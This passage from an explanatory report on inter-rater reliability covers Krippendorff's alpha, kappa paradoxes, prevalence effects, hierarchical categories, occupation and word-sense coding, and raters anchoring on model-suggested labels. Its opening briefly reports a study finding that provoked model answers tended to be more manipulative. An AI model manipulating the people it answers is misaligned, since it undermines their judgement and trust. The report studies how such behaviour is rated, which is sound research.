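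A simulation in the paper supports this reading, as three simulated raters who favoured one answer 72% of the time, whatever the question, reproduced the real majority-vote rate. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use the ratings to support the overall claim that the provoked answers tended to be more manipulative, and do not rely on agreement about each question. The individual votes still contained some information, since human majorities matched a language model's verdict on 84% of questions without ties, against 77% expected by chance.

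### The dispute over what alpha should measure

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases where raters agreed often but kappa was low, which researchers still call the kappa paradox. Critics later made the same complaint about alpha. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, by Zhao, Liu and Deng, examined the assumptions of 22 reliability indices. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that such complaints have grown since 2013, although alpha still dominates in communication research and kappa in other fields.

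Much of the criticism concerns how these coefficients estimate chance agreement. In *When to use Scott's π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?*, Zhao (2011) argued that alpha suits only raters whose first priority is to fill a fixed quota for each category and whose second is to guess as much as possible. Few raters behave like that. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adds that typical raters guess reluctantly, and traces the paradoxes to this mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour. Gwet objects to kappa on similar grounds, because its chance term treats two raters' verdicts as independent on every item, when we should expect people judging the same text to give related verdicts.

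Other critics want a coefficient that stays roughly constant for a given level of agreement, whatever the distribution of ratings. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, describe three hypothetical teams of three raters, who each estimate the experience of seven pilots. One team, in a city where most pilots are beginners, gives 20 ratings of one year and one of two years. It disagrees about only one pilot, yet its alpha is 0. Another team disagrees about all seven pilots but has a higher alpha, because its pilots vary much more in experience.

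Quarfoot and Levine found the same problem in real data. Eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 scales. The coefficients ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 for authenticity, where the ratings were very lopsided. For difficulty and novelty, where the ratings were more evenly spread, the coefficients were close together. The individual values are imprecise because there were so few problems, and their standard errors are often around 0.2. Quarfoot and Levine recommend the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered scales.

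Krippendorff answers that alpha has a different purpose. He describes an alpha of 0 as the result when observers cannot distinguish among the units they are rating or when they assign values at random. On this view, the team in the city of beginners has given almost no evidence that it can tell one pilot's experience from another's. The other team has given such evidence, even though its estimates are rough. If every rating is the same, observed and expected disagreement are both zero and alpha is undefined. Checco and colleagues report that Krippendorff would treat such data as completely unreliable. The reason is that raters who read every message in the firm's study and correctly marked every label "right" would produce the same data as raters who clicked "right" without reading.

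Artstein, who co-wrote the 2008 survey of agreement measures, gives an example that supports Krippendorff. In a text of about 19,000 words and other tokens, roughly 200 describe the renaming of a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Alpha would be −0.01, but PABAK would be 0.96 and AC1 would be 0.98, even though the annotators had not agreed on any instance of gene renaming.

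An example from Checco and colleagues is harder to settle. Two workers look for 50 relevant items in a set of 60. One marks all 60 as relevant, and the other marks only 40, all of them correctly. Each labels 50 items correctly, yet alpha is −0.19, lower than the value of about 0 that coin flips would give. The critics consider this absurd because both workers were honest and mostly right. But the first worker gave every item the same label, so comparing the two workers cannot show that either can tell relevant items from irrelevant ones.

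Checco and colleagues conclude that alpha conflates agreement among raters with the reliability of data. They propose a measure called Φ, which lets the ratings of each item cluster around a different value and estimates how tightly they cluster across all items. Φ avoids the prevalence effect because it does not use the spread of the whole dataset as its estimate of chance. The dispute over alpha is partly about terminology. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability coefficients indicate how far coders agree and says that Krippendorff once treated "reliability" and "agreement" as synonyms.

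Krippendorff is right about what lopsided data can show, and this matters to a firm that wants to know which of its labels are wrong. But an alpha near zero does not prove that the raters can't tell good labels from bad ones. The raters in the earlier example were right 90% of the time and still had an alpha of 0 when every label was correct. A high PABAK or AC1 would not prove that raters can tell the difference, since both can be high for annotators who never find the same thing. To find out whether its raters can, the firm needs ratings of more bad labels.

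### What to report and how to sample

An evaluator should first publish the full table of joint ratings, or at least raw agreement and how often raters used each mark. For two raters and two marks, a reader can recalculate pooled coefficients such as alpha and AC1 from the share of each mark and the raw agreement, as the *SCALE* figures show, but needs both. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (Nørregaard and Derczynski, 2022) shows that evaluators can estimate raw agreement without bias when each rater sees only some of the items, if missing ratings are unrelated to how much people agree on an item.

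A confidence interval is especially important when ratings are lopsided. Resampling the labels while holding expected disagreement fixed, as Hughes does, gives a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.90 for the evenly split study and −0.22 to 0.62 for the lopsided one, although both have 100 labels and the same raw agreement. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because about one resample in eight would contain neither of the two labels that both raters marked "wrong".

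Collecting more ratings at random would narrow the interval, but most would be for correct labels, so choosing a more balanced sample is usually more efficient. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. The firm does not know in advance which labels are wrong, but it can look for doubtful ones, such as those where the model reported low confidence or gave different answers on two runs.

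Suppose that a tenth of the firm's messages have doubtful labels, that half of those labels are wrong, and that all the other labels are correct. The classifier's accuracy is then 95%. With raters who are right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 messages gives an alpha of 0.25. Drawing 100 messages from the doubtful group and 100 from the rest raises alpha to 0.57. The raters are no more accurate than before, but wrong labels now make up about 25% of the sample instead of about 5%.

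The balanced sample makes the classifier look worse than it is. Raters would mark 50% of the doubtful labels and 90% of the others "right", or 70% of the whole sample. To estimate the share for all messages, the firm has to weight each group by its real share, which gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%. A random sample would also give 86% on average. This is still below the true accuracy of 95% because raters make mistakes, which need a separate correction. The reweighted estimate is slightly less precise than one from a random sample, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points instead of 2.5.

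The firm should report that the alpha of 0.57 is for the balanced sample. If it reweighted the ratings before calculating alpha, the value would return to 0.25, because the weighted ratings would be as lopsided as those from a random sample.

Balanced sampling may help less than this example suggests, because labels that are doubtful for a model may also be hard for people. If the raters were right about only 75% of the doubtful labels, alpha on the balanced sample would be 0.34. Some categories are also so rare that oversampling still leaves few cases. Ibrahim and colleagues oversampled messages with rare behaviours, but raters still marked explicit relationship references as present in only about 3% of ratings.

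## How agreement falls as categories become finer

Even expert raters usually agree less often on fine categories than on broad ones. Alpha's correction for chance gets smaller as raters use more categories, because random pairs of labels match less often, so the correction does not explain lower alpha on fine categories.

In the formula for nominal alpha in *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of audio tagging, the list of categories affects expected disagreement only through how often raters used each one. In a large study, expected disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the categories. If raters use q categories equally often, this is 1 − 1/q. The table shows alpha when two raters agree on half the items.

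| Evenly used categories | Expected disagreement | Alpha at 50% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

When raters use many categories evenly, expected disagreement is close to 1 and alpha is close to raw agreement. Uneven use lowers expected disagreement, which puts alpha further below raw agreement. If raters put 40% of messages under "Drafting" and spread the rest evenly over the other 19 leaves, expected disagreement is 0.82, and a raw agreement of 50% gives an alpha of 0.39.

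### Confusion between sibling leaves

Alpha falls at finer levels because raters confuse closely related leaves. Suppose the firm runs a label-choice study with two raters who use all 20 leaves equally often. They choose the same leaf for 50% of messages, sibling leaves for 35%, and leaves under different parents for 15%. Siblings are different leaves under the same parent, such as "Writing code" and "Fixing code".

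At leaf level, raters disagree 50% of the time and random pairs of labels would disagree 95% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.50/0.95, or 0.47. At parent level, the corresponding figures are 15% and 75%, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.75, or 0.80. If raters never confused siblings but still disagreed about the parent 15% of the time, leaf-level alpha would be 0.84, slightly above the parent-level value, so sibling mismatches account for the whole drop from 0.80 to 0.47.

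Merging leaves never lowers raw agreement, so a rise in raw agreement does not prove that the merged leaves belong together. Alpha is a better test. If the firm sorted its 20 leaves at random into four groups of five, raw agreement would rise from 50% to about 61%, but alpha would stay at 0.47 on average, because random merging reduces observed and expected disagreement in the same proportion. Merging by parent raises alpha to 0.80 because it combines the leaves that raters tend to confuse.

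### Giving partial credit for near misses

Leaf-level alpha gives a sibling mismatch the same weight as a confusion between "Fixing code" and "Insurance". A tree distance gives it less weight, commonly by counting the steps between two leaves along the branches. Siblings are two steps apart, one up to the parent and one down. Leaves under different parents are four steps apart, so a sibling mismatch counts as half a disagreement. For the firm's raters, observed disagreement is 0.15 + 0.35/2, or 0.325. Random pairs of labels would be siblings 20% of the time, so expected disagreement is 0.75 + 0.20/2, or 0.85. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.325/0.85, or 0.62.

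Counting steps assumes that the tree puts similar categories close together, which is not always true. For a message about a budgeting spreadsheet, "Household budgets" and "Spreadsheets" are both reasonable labels, but they are four steps apart. "Spreadsheets" and "Device faults" are only two steps apart, although few people would confuse them.

Another approach lets raters give more than one category and compares the sets. Passonneau (2006) proposed a distance for comparing them in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. The paper starts from the problem that a simple annotation scheme oversimplifies the material, while a detailed one captures distinctions that conventional coefficients measure badly.

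MASI starts with the Jaccard index, the number of categories two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It multiplies this by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one set contains the other, and by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a category the other lacks. Sets with nothing in common score 0. The distance is 1 minus the result. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that MASI does not correct for chance by itself, so researchers usually use it as the distance function in alpha.

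The message asking for an Excel formula for a car loan shows how much the scores can differ. The table includes the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared categories divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes.

| First rater | Second rater | Exact match | Dice | MASI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Spreadsheets; Loans and debt | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Spreadsheets; Loans and debt | Spreadsheets; Household budgets | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

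In *Auto-Features* (2026), annotators decided which features from a catalogue matched a record about a car. The paper reports four measures of agreement on the same answers (exact match, Dice, Cohen's kappa and alpha with MASI), so readers can see how much of the agreement depends on partial credit and how much on the correction for chance.

Set distances also work on a tree if each answer includes the parent category. A rater who picks "Fixing code" is then recorded as answering "Computing; Fixing code", which is at a MASI distance of 0.89 from "Computing; Writing code". An unsure rater who answers only "Computing" is at a distance of 0.67 from either subcategory, because that answer is a less specific version of both. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), which let annotators give several emotions to one utterance, used MASI within alpha partly for this property. MASI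 would suit a codebook that tells raters to stop at the parent when a message gives too little detail to choose a subcategory.

All these distances are defensible, and they give very different values for the same choices by the firm's two raters.

| How alpha treats siblings | Weight of a sibling mismatch | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| As a full disagreement | 1 | 0.47 |
| MASI on parent and leaf | 0.89 | 0.50 |
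| Jaccard on parent and leaf | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Steps in the tree | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Steps in the tree, squared | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| As an agreement (parent level) | 0 | 0.80 |

By Krippendorff's cut-offs, the six values range from unusable to reliable, so here too the evaluator should choose the distance before seeing the ratings. Readers might not notice a later choice, because "alpha with a hierarchical distance" sounds more careful than plain alpha. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) adds that a badly chosen distance can increase measured disagreement across a whole study. An evaluator may then wrongly attribute the added disagreement to the difficulty of the task. The choice can also be hard to check. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) found no public software that could calculate alpha for annotations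 in the form of graphs, so it extended existing code with its own distances.

The evaluator should base the weight for siblings on how much a sibling error would matter to the people who use the labels. Readers could apply a different weight if the evaluator published the shares of exact matches, sibling mismatches and mismatches between parents, along with how often raters used each leaf.

### Experts coding occupations

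Occupation coding offers some of the best evidence on agreement about fine categories, because statistical agencies and researchers have long sorted job descriptions into detailed taxonomies. Many countries use or adapt the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), in which each extra digit of a code narrows the category. Coders usually have training and a long manual, so lack of knowledge explains less of their disagreement than it would for lay raters.

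For *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics*, Beręsewicz, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024) hired three experts from Polish public employment offices to code about 10,000 online job advertisements. All three coded the same 100 advertisements, of which 98 could be compared. The researchers then showed the experts the results and invited them to change their codes.

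| Digits | Categories | All three agreed, before review | All three agreed, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 79.9% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 43 | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 445 | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| 6 | 2,911 | 59.2% | 68.5% |

The number of categories does not predict the size of the drop well. Agreement fell by little more than one percentage point from 10 categories to 43, but by 12 points from 43 to 445. When the experts agreed on the broad group, they usually agreed on the next digit too, and most of their disagreements were over later digits. The sample is small, however, and the 95% interval for the 59.2% figure runs from 49% to 69%.

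The experts changed 29 codes in the review, which removed about a quarter of the disagreements at six digits. Some of these disagreements were probably slips. But the experts had seen the results by then, so the higher figures do not measure how well independent coders would agree. The remaining disagreements arose mainly because the advertisements left out relevant details about education or skills, which even experts cannot recover from the text.

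In some disagreements, both codes were acceptable. Beręsewicz and colleagues also compared the experts' codes with those that employment office staff had already given to some of the advertisements. Two of the experts later re-examined 59 discrepancies and concluded that both codes were correct in 11.

In Germany, Maaz, Trautwein and colleagues (2009), in *Intercoder-reliability for coding occupations according to ISCO-88*, sent descriptions of the jobs of 300 school-leavers' parents to two commercial coding institutes, without telling either about the other. Two students with no previous experience also coded the jobs after some training. These are the results for fathers' jobs.

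| Digits | Categories | Institutes, raw agreement | Institutes, kappa | Students, raw agreement | Students, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74.7% | 0.68 | 74.7% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 28 | 66.0% | 0.63 | 67.6% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 116 | 55.6% | 0.54 | 59.6% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 390 | 47.8% | 0.47 | 49.8% | 0.49 |

Correcting for chance lowers the institutes' agreement by about seven points at one digit and by less than one point at four digits, so nearly all of the fall in kappa comes from real differences between the coders, as in the firm's example. Two organisations that sell occupation coding gave the same four-digit code to fewer than half of the fathers. Some distinctions are very fine. For example, bank cashiers and bank counter clerks have adjacent codes, and a short answer on a questionnaire often fits either.

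The students agreed with each other about as often as the institutes did on fathers' jobs, and slightly less often on mothers' jobs (47% compared with 52% at four digits). Commercial experience therefore made little difference to consistency, though both students had a coding manual and training, which lay raters often lack.

### When fine disagreements do little harm

Education researchers convert occupation codes like those in the German study into scores for socio-economic status, and neighbouring occupations often have similar scores. Maaz and colleagues found that status scores based on the two institutes' codes correlated at 0.85 for fathers and 0.86 for mothers. Average status did not differ significantly between coders, and neither did the correlations of status with school grades or the number of books at home.

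Massing, Wasmer and colleagues (2019), in *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?*, found much the same when several German agencies coded answers from two surveys. Kappa was about 0.5 at four digits, but the reliability of the derived status scores was between 0.82 and 0.90. They also found that the agencies sometimes differed systematically. Such differences do not average out in a larger sample, so two agencies could produce equally good status scores and still report different numbers of people in an occupation, such as bank cashiers.

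Health researchers use occupation codes to estimate what people were exposed to at work. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a language-model coder on 36,062 job descriptions from a health study. The model matched the reference code at the fourth level in 42.6% of cases, while agreement between human coders was 51–56%. When the team converted the codes into exposure estimates, accuracy was 89.9–98.6%. Part of that improvement may be a prevalence effect, since raw accuracy is high for any hazard that most jobs do not involve.

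Buckner-Petty, Dale and Evanoff (2019), in *Efficiency of autocoding programs for converting job descriptors into standard occupational classification*, found a similar pattern with a measure less open to that objection. They compared two coding programs with human coders on data from two American health studies. For one program, kappa fell from 0.75–0.82 with two-digit codes to 0.41–0.63 with six-digit codes. For the other, it fell from 0.55–0.70 to 0.30–0.41. They then used the codes to look up six physical aspects of each job, such as the strength it required, and measured agreement on these values with intraclass correlations. This agreement was good or excellent in most comparisons, even though the programs often disagreed with people about the exact occupation.

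Each derived score is in effect a distance function based on the study's purpose, in which two codes are close if they lead to the same conclusion. This justifies partial credit better than the shape of the tree does, but only for that purpose. The firm could do the same if, for example, it wanted to know the total cost of handling its messages and had an estimated cost per message for each leaf.

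### Lexicographers choosing word senses

Dictionaries pose a similar problem, because many words have several closely related meanings. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three professional lexicographers to independently choose the meaning of a word in each of 363 passages. The options came from WordNet, a large database that divides words into very fine senses. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the passages (Fleiss' kappa = 0.537).

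One passage, about a court ruling, said there was "no evidence" that passion had driven the jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", a basis for belief, and the third chose the legal sense. Both choices are defensible, and choosing one over the other would change few readers' understanding of the sentence.

Philippov and colleagues then merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts and scored the same answers again. All three lexicographers now agreed on 63.1% of the passages, and kappa rose to 0.740. Merging resolved 42.7% of the cases where the lexicographers had not been unanimous. The researchers had devised these broader concepts themselves, but kappa also rose, to between 0.575 and 0.683, with three public sets of categories.

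Part of the rise comes from chance matches, which are more likely when there are fewer senses to choose from. The kappa calculation misses this because it pools the senses of all the words, so its estimate of chance agreement is almost zero. A lexicographer who sees the word "evidence" chooses only among the senses of "evidence". Merging senses cut the average number of options per passage from 7.7 to 4.2, which raised the average probability of a chance match from 0.21 to 0.37. With a chance correction based on each word's own list of senses, agreement still rose substantially, from 0.43 to 0.60, but both values are lower than the pooled kappas.

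The researchers also merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and size of the groups the same. Random merging raised kappa by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.203 for the real concepts, and no random merge matched the real concepts' gain. Nearly half of the observed rise could have come from having fewer options, and the rest came from merging senses that experts confuse. In the firm's example, random merging does not raise alpha on average because all the messages share one list of leaves, so merging lowers expected disagreement along with observed disagreement.

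The researchers chose each of the 363 passages because the results of several language model runs conflicted with its existing label, so lexicographers would probably agree more often on ordinary passages.

### Alpha layer by layer

The study of software engineering taxonomies by Nakashima and colleagues reports alpha at every layer. The raters were three language models, so the results are not evidence about how people would rate the same material, but they do show how much the pattern of agreement across layers differs between taxonomies. The table covers the seven multi-layer taxonomies that human researchers made.

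| Material | Categories, top layer / leaves | Alpha, top layer | Alpha, deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that violate common sense | 3 / 23 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Unreliable Dockerfiles | 7 / 29 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Bugs in C++ object-oriented features | 6 / 17 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Issues with fairness software | 6 / 10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Issues in quantum software | 5 / 69 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Errors of meaning in AI-written code | 7 / 13 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
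| Errors of syntax in AI-written code | 7 / 14 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Alpha fell in five taxonomies and rose slightly in two. Raw agreement can never be higher at a deeper layer, because raters who choose the same leaf must also have chosen the same parent. But agreement by chance also falls, so alpha rises if raters rarely confuse siblings. In the firm's example, leaf-level alpha would be higher than parent-level alpha if sibling mismatches made up less than 4% of all pairs, instead of 35%. In the two taxonomies of code errors, the models disagreed mostly about the broad type of error, so merging the leaves would not have helped.

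Overlap between categories also seems to matter. Among taxonomies that language models generated, those with less overlap tended to have a higher alpha at the deepest layer, with a rank correlation of 0.31. Language models also scored the overlap, so this is only modest evidence. For the quantum software issues, one method produced trees that averaged more than three times as many categories as the human version, and alpha at the fourth layer was 0.37. The other method's trees were close to the human version in size, and alpha was 0.47.

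### Whether to merge categories

Broader categories usually give a higher alpha for label choice, so an evaluator can nearly always improve a disappointing result by merging some. In *Intercoder agreement*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, Litkowski describes how the OntoNotes project, which labelled word senses in a large collection of texts, regrouped senses until annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. Litkowski was concerned that this might hide whether the senses in a group belonged together. Merging categories to reach a high agreement target can also remove distinctions that people need. For example, Polish authorities use forecasts of demand for particular occupations when deciding how to subsidise vocational education, and ten broad groups would be useless for that, however reliably experts could assign them.

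Passonneau, like Krippendorff, holds that the agreement needed depends on how the data will be used, so the firm has to decide for each leaf whether to merge it with another. Suppose that mismatches between "Writing code" and "Fixing code" make up 4 of the 35 percentage points of sibling mismatches. Merging these two leaves would raise alpha from 0.47 to 0.51, but the firm would lose a distinction, which it may not need if the same team handles both kinds of message. "Symptoms" and "Medicines" may be just as easy to confuse, but if the firm wants to find messages about side effects, it should keep them separate and improve the codebook.

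The firm can also keep all 20 leaves and report results at both levels. It could use the parent-level figures for claims about how much customers use the assistant for health or computing, and attach a warning to claims about individual leaves. This is safer than merging the leaves permanently, because nobody can recover the finer distinctions if raters chose only among broad categories.

However, the raters in the firm's actual study rated the model's labels rather than choosing leaf labels themselves, so the firm cannot calculate parent-level alpha or use a tree distance. It would have to ask raters separately whether the parent category was right, or run a label-choice study on part of the sample.

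Asking about the parent could even lower alpha. A model is right about the parent at least as often as about the leaf, so the ratings would usually be more lopsided. For example, if the model were right about 80% of leaves and 95% of parents, raters who are right 90% of the time would have an alpha of 0.53 for leaves and 0.25 for parents.

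## What lack of subject knowledge does to ratings

Trained coders who know their subject still disagree about fine categories. Lay raters have the same difficulty and also make mistakes that an expert would avoid. Some of these mistakes vary from message to message and lower agreement. Others are habits of one rater, such as marking more strictly than everyone else, which usually lower agreement too but show up in that rater's totals. Mistakes that all the raters share raise raw agreement, so nobody could spot them from the ratings alone.

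| Source of the mistake | Example from the firm's study | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not understanding the message | Not knowing that amlodipine is a medicine | Shared error if the wording suggests one wrong reading; random disagreement if raters guess |
| Not understanding the category name | Thinking that "Loans and debt" excludes mortgages | Lasting difference between raters |
| Not knowing the boundary between siblings | Putting side effects under "Symptoms" | Shared error if everyday usage favours one leaf; otherwise a lasting difference |
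| Falling back on a familiar or broad category | Treating any request that involves a document as "Drafting" | Shared error |
| Accepting a label because the model proposed it | Marking an unfamiliar label "right" | Shared error |
| Applying a different standard | Marking a label "right" only if it covers the whole message | Lasting difference between raters |
| Paying little attention | Clicking at random, or always clicking "right" | Random disagreement in the first case; higher raw agreement in the second |

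Even some training in the subject may not prevent such mistakes. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks during a semester-long course. The students decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed the speaker's feelings (Affect), assessed a person (Judgement) or assessed a thing (Appreciation). Two students labelled each talk. Alpha for the three classes ranged from −0.04 to 0.54, depending on the class and the subject of the talks.

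Students sometimes seem to have chosen a label because of a single word. One chose Judgement for "I think it's been a weird 100 years", perhaps because "weird" often describes people, although here it describes a period of time. Another chose Affect for a sentence about people who didn't like some music, although the guidelines limited Affect to the speaker's own feelings. In both cases the second student chose a different label, so the mistake appeared as disagreement, but it would have appeared as agreement if the same word had misled both students.

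This may have happened with the entertainment talks. The students agreed relatively well about which of those sentences were evaluative. But when Imamovic and colleagues added the labels of a senior researcher, who had labelled 440 sentences, 40 from each subject, agreement on the entertainment talks was among the lowest. The evidence is weak because there were so few sentences per subject. In psychology, by contrast, the students agreed poorly with each other on the three classes, but alpha for Affect was at least 0.83 once the researcher's labels were included.

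### Errors that every rater makes

All three lay raters accepted "Symptoms" for the message about swollen ankles because they did not recognise the swelling as a side effect of amlodipine. Lay raters can also all reject a correct label. Suppose a customer asks why a macro gives a "type mismatch" error when a workbook opens, and the model correctly chooses "Fixing code". Raters who don't know that a macro is a small program think the message is about spreadsheets and mark the label "wrong".

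Suppose 160 of the firm's 200 labels are correct. Suppose also that raters, using only "right" and "wrong", judge 90% of labels correctly and make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens if 20 labels depend on technical knowledge the raters lack.

| What raters do with the 20 technical labels | Raw agreement | Alpha | Share marked "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge them as well as the others | 82% | 0.53 | 74% |
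| Guess (all 20 labels are wrong) | 79% | 0.38 | 78% |
| All accept them (all 20 labels are wrong) | 84% | 0.43 | 83% |
| All reject them (all 20 labels are correct) | 84% | 0.64 | 65% |

Both shared errors raise raw agreement, but they affect alpha differently. Accepting wrong labels makes the ratings more lopsided, so alpha is lower than it would be if the raters knew the subject, though higher than if they guessed. Rejecting correct labels makes the ratings more even and raises alpha to 0.64, the highest in the table, although the share marked "right" is 15 percentage points below the classifier's true accuracy of 80%.

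### Different standards in an astronomy pilot

Raters who understand an item equally well can also differ in how much they require before applying a label. This may have happened in a pilot study by Mao (2026), *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, which checked whether later astronomy papers had taken up research questions that computer systems generated from earlier ones. A non-expert and a commissioned professional annotation team each used the abstracts of later papers to label 90 questions. One set of labels recorded whether each question was answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed, and a second recorded whether the later papers supported its premise. Raw agreement was 41–44%, and kappa was 0.17 for both sets.

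The non-expert marked 9 questions "not addressed" and the professional team marked 24. That difference alone guarantees at least 15 disagreements out of roughly 50. Mao suggests that the two differed in how sceptical they were that later work had substantially resolved a question, and that the codebook did not specify how sceptical to be. The paper concludes that the taxonomy was underdetermined, meaning its definitions did not lead careful readers to the same label, even with ordered decision steps and worked examples.

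This explanation is plausible, but so is lack of knowledge. A reader who doesn't know the field may think a paper answers a question when it only discusses the same topic. With one non-expert and one professional team, the study cannot separate the two explanations or show how non-experts in general would differ from professionals.

### Where non-experts did well

Early evidence on paid online workers was encouraging. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected ten labels per item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one task, workers rated the emotions in 100 news headlines. A single worker's ratings correlated with those of experts at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.58 for a single expert. The averaged ratings of four workers were about as good as one expert's across the six emotions, but for fear,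 even ten workers did not quite match an expert.

In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose among three meanings: the head of an organisation, the head of a country other than the United States, and the US president. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one passage, where the expert label had wrongly classed an Egyptian president as the head of an organisation.

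Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought non-experts could learn easily. Most adults already know the three meanings of "president". Far fewer can tell apart 37 kinds of sparrow, one of the tasks in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015). Mechanical Turk workers and experienced birdwatchers used the same interface, which included a gallery of pictures for each species. Even the majority answer of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. A single birdwatcher was more accurate than ten workers combined, and took a median of about 8 seconds per picture, compared with 19 for the workers.

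Random mistakes are unlikely to explain that result unless each worker was very inaccurate. If ten workers were each right half the time and otherwise picked one of the other 36 species at random, their most common answer would be wrong only about 3% of the time. If they tended to confuse the same similar-looking species, it would be wrong much more often.

Van Horn and colleagues also asked people to mark the positions of body parts such as the beak. Mechanical Turk workers were as accurate as bird enthusiasts at this and tended to be faster. Since the workers could do careful work when it required little knowledge of birds, carelessness is a poor explanation for their failure to identify species.

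*PROXANN* gives weaker evidence of the same kind for text. Crowd workers completed a training exercise and attention checks, and scored how well documents fitted a category. Hoyle and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.55–0.71 for Wikipedia articles, depending on the algorithm that grouped them, and 0.31–0.37 for summaries of US Congress bills. Workers probably knew less about legislation, but the algorithms may also have grouped the bills less coherently. When the groups came from Wikipedia's own categories, alpha was 0.80, so the workers could do the task when the categories were clear.

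Some categories are harder to label than others, even for trained annotators. Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues, in *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, had half a dozen equally trained annotators choose meanings for ten words, with 100 sentences per word. Agreement varied widely between words, and the variation did not correlate with the number of meanings available. Passonneau, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicity and word sense*, used both trained and untrained annotators and again found that reliability depended on the word. When they used an algorithm to infer the correct meanings from different sets of labels, its performance seemed to depend on the quality of the labels rather than on whether the annotators were trained, though they describe the support for this as tentative.

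In the German occupation study, too, students with some training agreed on fathers' jobs about as often as commercial coders did. Lay status is therefore a poor guide to rating quality unless we know something about the category. The firm's raters may recognise "Translation" as well as anyone and still be unable to judge "Medicines".

### Accepting a label because the model proposed it

The firm's raters see the model's label before they form a view of their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can affect labels in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main part used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. The codebook had 20 narrow labels under seven broad ones, and a quote could have several labels. Five workers labelled each quote without help, and other groups of five labelled it after seeing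 GPT-4's suggestions.

| GPT-4 labels that the workers also gave | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five workers | 40% | 81–87% |
| All five workers | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous agreement was highest when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

The suggestions made the model look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses correct ones. F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text, although the model's answers were the same. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the conversations. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotes according to unassisted workers and 19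 according to assisted ones.

No expert labelled the quotes, so the experiment cannot show how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. Some may have reminded workers of labels they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models identify speakers' attributes from text, a model found the label "vegetarian", which annotators had missed, for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Whether a suggestion helps or misleads workers, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the label is right. Alpha is also likely to rise, because they have all seen the same answer.

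A smaller study, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), found that showing annotators the model's labels had less effect. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70–80% of the time. When they couldn't see the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. Two annotators and 40 texts are too few to rule out a substantial effect. People may also rely less on suggestions about emotions, which they feel able to judge for themselves, than on suggestions about an unfamiliar subject.

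Lay raters sometimes reject correct labels. Van Horn and colleagues asked experts to recheck a widely used collection of bird photographs. Its creators had searched an image website for each species and filtered the results using votes from Mechanical Turk workers, much as the firm's raters accept or reject the model's labels. The experts found that about 4.4% of the photographs in the collection were mislabeled and that the workers had filtered out an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs for each species.

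A stricter rule requiring five votes from workers would have removed many more correct photographs, at least three quarters of the total. For 40 species, the experts judged 5,257 of the search results correct, but only 1,277 results had received five votes.

### Remedies

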